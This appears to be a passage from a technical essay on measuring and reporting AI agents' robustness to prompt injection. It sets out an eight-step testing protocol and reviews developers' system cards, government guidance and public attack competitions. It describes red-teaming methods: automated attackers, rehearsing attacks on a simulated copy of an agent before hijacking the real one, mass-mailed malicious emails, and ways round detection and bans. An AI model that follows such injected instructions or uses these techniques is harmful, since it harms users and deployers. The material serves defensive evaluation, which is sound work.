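A robustness claim about a named set of attacks covers only those attacks, so a new attack does not refute it. The claim can stay true long after it stops being useful. For example, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, OpenAI retired two of its older injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

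A claim that an agent resists attackers with a given budget can become false even if the agent doesn't change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests with Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 9.3% of the attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. This version made the same number of attempts in the same scenarios, and 56.9% succeeded. Until then, a claim that attackers with 200 attempts succeed less than 10% of the time would have looked sound. If the budget also covered the attacker's training, the new result might not refute the claim, so a developer has to say what the budget includes.

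A pool claim can also stay true but lose its value, as it did when A3 turned up in the earlier example.

A proof holds only under its assumptions. Nasr and colleagues explain that in formal security these typically limit the attacker's computing power. If an attacker violates the assumptions, the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees that the agent is protected.

### A protocol in eight steps

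These steps produce the evidence for the first three kinds of claim. A proof has to be checked separately, but the same tests can show whether the deployed agent meets the proof's assumptions.

1. Fix the threat model and decide who moves last. In the example with two defenses, the order of moves alone could change the success rate from 20% to 50%. This step costs little money, but it limits what the developer can claim later.

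2. Freeze the defender. Record its model, instructions, filters, tools, settings and any backup model, because an attacker faces all of them together. Anthropic's earlier cards had labeled some runs "without thinking", meaning without private reasoning before the answer. Those runs had in fact used it, because a default setting had changed. The cost of freezing is delay, since improvements have to wait for the next round of testing.

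3. Train or recruit attackers against the frozen defender, including some that nobody used in its development. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, according to *GPT-Red*, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train it. On a set of Gray Swan's attacks, the estimated success rate against the same model was 27% within 15 attempts. The tests differ in other ways too, so familiarity may explain only part of the gap. In Go, new attackers also beat a defender that had learned to beat its old ones. Outside attackers cost money: the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed had a prize pool of $40,000, or about $5 per successful attack, before the cost of running the models.

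4. Plot success against the attack budget. Anthropic has probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Against the stronger Shade, they cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. The probes would slow a patient attacker down without stopping it. Each setting took 8,000 attempts, and Anthropic reports 12 settings for this attacker.

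5. Measure ordinary usefulness, because an agent that refuses everything is easy to defend. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, a framework for testing groups of agents, report how far each defense lowers the share of harmless tasks that the agents complete. This requires a second set of tasks, without attacks, for every version of the defender.

6. Build the cross-play table by running every attacker against every defender. Hagag and colleagues found that two defenses that check each action cut a compromised agent's success by 60 points on coding tasks, but gave no measurable protection against agents that colluded. A test with only the first kind of attack would have made them look like good general defenses. The cost grows quickly with the size of the pool.

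7. Report each defender's worst case, its equilibrium rating and an interval for its rank. The worst case matters to someone deploying a single defender, and the equilibrium rating shows how it does against the attack mixture that is hardest for the whole pool. The interval shows whether noise could have produced the order. The calculations are cheap, but narrow intervals need many scenarios.

8. Repeat after any change on either side. A tester can keep the old results and run only the new pairings, plus a sample of old attacks to catch forgotten defenses. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods for this purpose. The cost never ends, because attackers keep improving even when the developer changes nothing.

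### One set of results, two claims

Suppose a developer tests version 3 of an email assistant on 100 tasks, drawn at random from those its customers perform. The table shows in how many tasks each attacker succeeded at least once:

| Attacker | Within 10 queries | Within 100 queries | Within 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own, used in training | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Outside attacker P | 1 | 4 | 23 |
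| Outside attacker Q | 0 | 2 | 11 |

The assistant completes 88% of ordinary tasks, compared with 91% when its filter is off.

The claim "Adaptive attackers fail against our assistant 96% of the time" would be unsound. The 96% comes from P's results at 100 queries, and P succeeded much more often with 1,000. It is also the share of tasks on which P failed when allowed up to 100 attempts, not the failure rate of a single attack. And results from two attackers cannot represent all adaptive attackers.

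A sound claim would read, "We tested version 3, with its filter on, against two attackers we had not used to develop it. The stronger one succeeded in 4 of 100 randomly chosen customer tasks within 100 queries, and in 23 of them within 1,000 queries. With 95% confidence, neither would succeed in more than 9% of such tasks within 100 queries. The filter lowers the completion rate on ordinary tasks from 91% to 88%. We will test again if we change the model, filter or tools, or if a stronger attacker becomes available."

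The 9% is an upper limit. An attacker with that true success rate would succeed on four or fewer of 100 tasks only 5% of the time. The limit needs no correction for picking the stronger of the two attackers, because using the higher count can only raise it. It would not cover a third attacker.

### Defenders that respond during the test

Keeping the defender fixed makes a test repeatable and ties each result to a particular version. In deployment, however, developers watch for attacks, ban accounts and release patches. OpenAI, for example, uses trained refusals and automatic classifiers, but also detects cyber abuse offline and tries to disrupt the people behind it.

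A frozen defender can include automatic responses. If an agent remembers the conversation, or blocks a sender after three suspicious emails, the tester can reset it and run the same rule again. If staff write a patch during the test, they change the rule, so the results before and after the patch belong to different defenders.

#### Detection

Detection limits how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and each failure leads to a ban 5% of the time. The chance of succeeding before a ban is:

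0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

Without detection, an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed eventually. Banning detected accounts limits the number of attempts, but an attacker with ten separate accounts would still succeed on at least one of them about 84% of the time. A claim that relies on detection should therefore state how hard it is for a banned attacker to return.

Attackers can also practice where nobody is watching. OpenAI let GPT-Red refine its attacks on a simulated copy of an agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including canceling another customer's order. Monitoring the real agent would have missed all the practice attempts.

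Detection can also come too late. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If the agents handling those inboxes all read it within minutes, a ban an hour later protects none of them. For such attacks, a developer should report how much harm could occur before anyone responds.

#### Patching

When an agent is patched during a test, the attack success rate should be reported separately for each version. If attacks succeed 10% of the time before the patch and 2% afterwards, with equal numbers of attempts, the combined rate is 6%, which is wrong for both versions.

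The test can also measure how the developer responds to new attacks. For example, a developer might claim that its staff can stop a newly discovered attack, and variants of it written by outside attackers, within 24 hours. The variants matter because a patch may block only the original wording.

#### Randomization

If the defender chooses its safeguards at random, a tester should fix the probabilities and let the draws vary. The claim also has to say how often the defender draws, because this affects how often repeated attacks succeed. In the example with two defenses and two attacks, the defender uses D1 with probability 3/8, and either attack succeeds 35% of the time. If the attacker gets two tries and the defender draws again before each one, the attacker succeeds at least once 1 − 0.65² ≈ 58% of the time. If the defender draws only once for both tries, the attacker can try A1 and then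 A2. At least one of them works 64% of the time against D1 and 60% of the time against D2, so the attacker succeeds 3/8 × 64% + 5/8 × 60% = 61.5% of the time.

### Official guidance

CAISI's guidance on agent hijacking covers the early steps of the protocol best. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in one AgentDojo environment, then tested them on the remaining tasks. CAISI reports that the new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. Because this rate was measured on new tasks, it shows that the attacks were not merely fitted to particular requests. They also worked in the other three environments.

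CAISI also recommends repeating attack attempts and reporting results separately for each malicious task. Its staff added threats that the benchmark lacked, such as making an agent download and run an unknown program. In January 2026, NIST asked for comments to inform future voluntary guidelines on agent security.

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* deals with misuse, where the user is the attacker, but much of it also applies to injection. It asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, then describe the safeguards and gather evidence that they work. Outsiders should collect some of that evidence or review it. Developers should also plan regular reassessments and explain in writing why they believe the safeguards are sufficient and will remain so.

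This is closer to a complete claim than a list of success rates, because it links the evidence to a requirement and a date for checking again. Its five steps leave the developer to choose the attack budget and how to compare defenders.

### What developers report

Developers' reports improved during 2026. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 reported prompt injection tests on only one surface, connectors to outside services, with attacks OpenAI already knew. By September, the GPT-6 Astra card included attackers held out of training and plots of worst-case success against the number of attempts, but these results were for jailbreaks. The main prompt injection test used GPT-Red, whose approach OpenAI had also used to train the model, and the failure rate fell from 3.77% for the previous model to 0.21%.

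Anthropic breaks down its injection results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. This matters because results can vary widely with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that no attack on the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th.

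Anthropic's September card also contains the beginnings of a cross-play table. These are the shares of successful attempts in coding scenarios, with thinking on:

| Model | Original Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
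| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

Without probes, Opus 5 ranked second against the original attacker and last against the stronger one. The stronger attacker did better against every model, so an equilibrium attacker would use only that one, and each model's equilibrium rating would equal its worst case. By that rating, Sonnet 5 ranks first without probes and Fable 5.1 ranks first with them. The ranking with probes is close to a tie, since the attacker succeeded at least once in 35 of 40 scenarios against Sonnet 5 and 36 against Fable 5.1. Anthropic marks the best scores in its tables but says the markings ignore the margin of error.

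The Fable 5.1 results also show why a robustness claim should describe the backup model as part of the defender. When a classifier detects possible cyber misuse, it sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests and accounted for all the successes. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack.

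That zero is weaker evidence about Fable 5.1 than it looks, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests to the backup. Gray Swan also trained the original Shade on earlier Claude models. If the stronger version was trained on them too, it may have been better at attacking the backup than at attacking Fable 5.1.

Both companies also use a fixed set of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's card gives 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The two companies used slightly different sets and different safeguards, so the small gap between Astra and Gemini is not enough to rank one above the other.

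The tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon by Kurakin and colleagues, described earlier, cover the threat model, adaptive attackers and several attack budgets. Because the tests excluded Google's external safeguards, they support a claim about the model rather than about a complete product.

### Public attack competitions

Competitions supply attackers whom the developer didn't choose. Gray Swan ran one for AI agents in 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), and used the successful attacks in public benchmarks and live leaderboards. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed now recurs, with six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026 listed in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection. The report also describes a three-week bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools.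 Such a bounty tests something closer to what users run.

To make their comparison fairer, Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and varied which model each participant saw first. Most models faced 130 to 160 people. Participants could still choose where to spend their time, so the models did not face equal attack effort. A few skilled people also had a large influence on the results.

For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Participants showed no sign of running out of attacks, so they would probably have found more in a longer competition. The number of attempts also affects how safe even the safest model, Claude Opus 4.5, appears. Only 0.5% of attempts on it succeeded, but participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of its 37 scenarios.

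Old competition attacks are useful for testing new models, but the results depend on which models the attacks originally beat. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded against Opus 4.5. A fixed set of attacks drawn mostly from those that beat weak models would therefore make a strong model look almost unbeatable. Models that attackers targeted directly look weaker than they are, as the earlier replays of old attacks showed, and Anthropic now leaves such models out of its comparisons.

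The table summarizes how published practice compares with the protocol:

| Practice | Steps it meets | Steps it partly meets | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's hijacking tests | Threat model, frozen defender, fitted attackers | Budget, by repeating the same attacks | Usefulness, cross-play table |
| UK AISI's principles | Threat model, repeated assessment | Outside attackers, as one source of evidence | Budget, cross-play table |
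| Anthropic's September card | Threat model, budget, tests at each release | Outside attackers, cross-play table | Rank intervals |
| OpenAI's September card | Usefulness, regression tests | Budget and held-out attackers, for jailbreaks | Cross-play table |
| Gray Swan's competitions | Threat model, outside attackers, regular repetition | Cross-play, by replaying attacks | Equal budgets, usefulness |

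### Unrestricted attackers or equal budgets

Nasr and colleagues put no artificial limit on the attacker's computing power because they want to know whether a defense works at all. A limit would also let developers get a good result easily, since almost any agent looks robust if the limit is low enough.

Researchers who compare defenders have a reason to cap the attack budget. If a tester spends a month attacking one agent and a day attacking another, the first may look weaker only because it was attacked for longer. Jain and colleagues allowed every pairing of an attacker and a defender the same 15 rounds.

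Agents attacked for the same number of rounds may still face attacks of different strength. Jain and colleagues point out that an attacking model may be unable to write some attacks and may refuse to write others. An attacker trained on one company's models may also work less well against another's. The ranking of two agents can change with more attempts, so a fair comparison at 15 rounds may pick the wrong agent for someone who expects attackers to make thousands.

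*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) argues instead that testers should start from realistic threats to a product and examine the whole system. Anthropic's results support testing the whole system. Testers who looked only at the requests Fable 5.1 answered itself would have missed the weak backup model, and testing without probes overstated how often an attempt would succeed against a product that uses them.

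It is harder to agree on how realistic the attacker is. Anthropic calls the stronger Shade test highly permissive because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and could try each one 200 times. Few attackers would know a particular user's task so well, but many people use the same popular agents for similar tasks, and attackers can practice on their own copy of an agent, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine. A developer who excludes such attackers should explain what would stop them from practicing.

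When money is limited, a sensible compromise is to spend the same amount attacking each defender, then spend the rest attacking those that did best. The extra work tests whether the leaders are robust or merely better than weak rivals. If the tester finds a new attack, they should adapt it to the other defenders with similar effort before changing the ranking.
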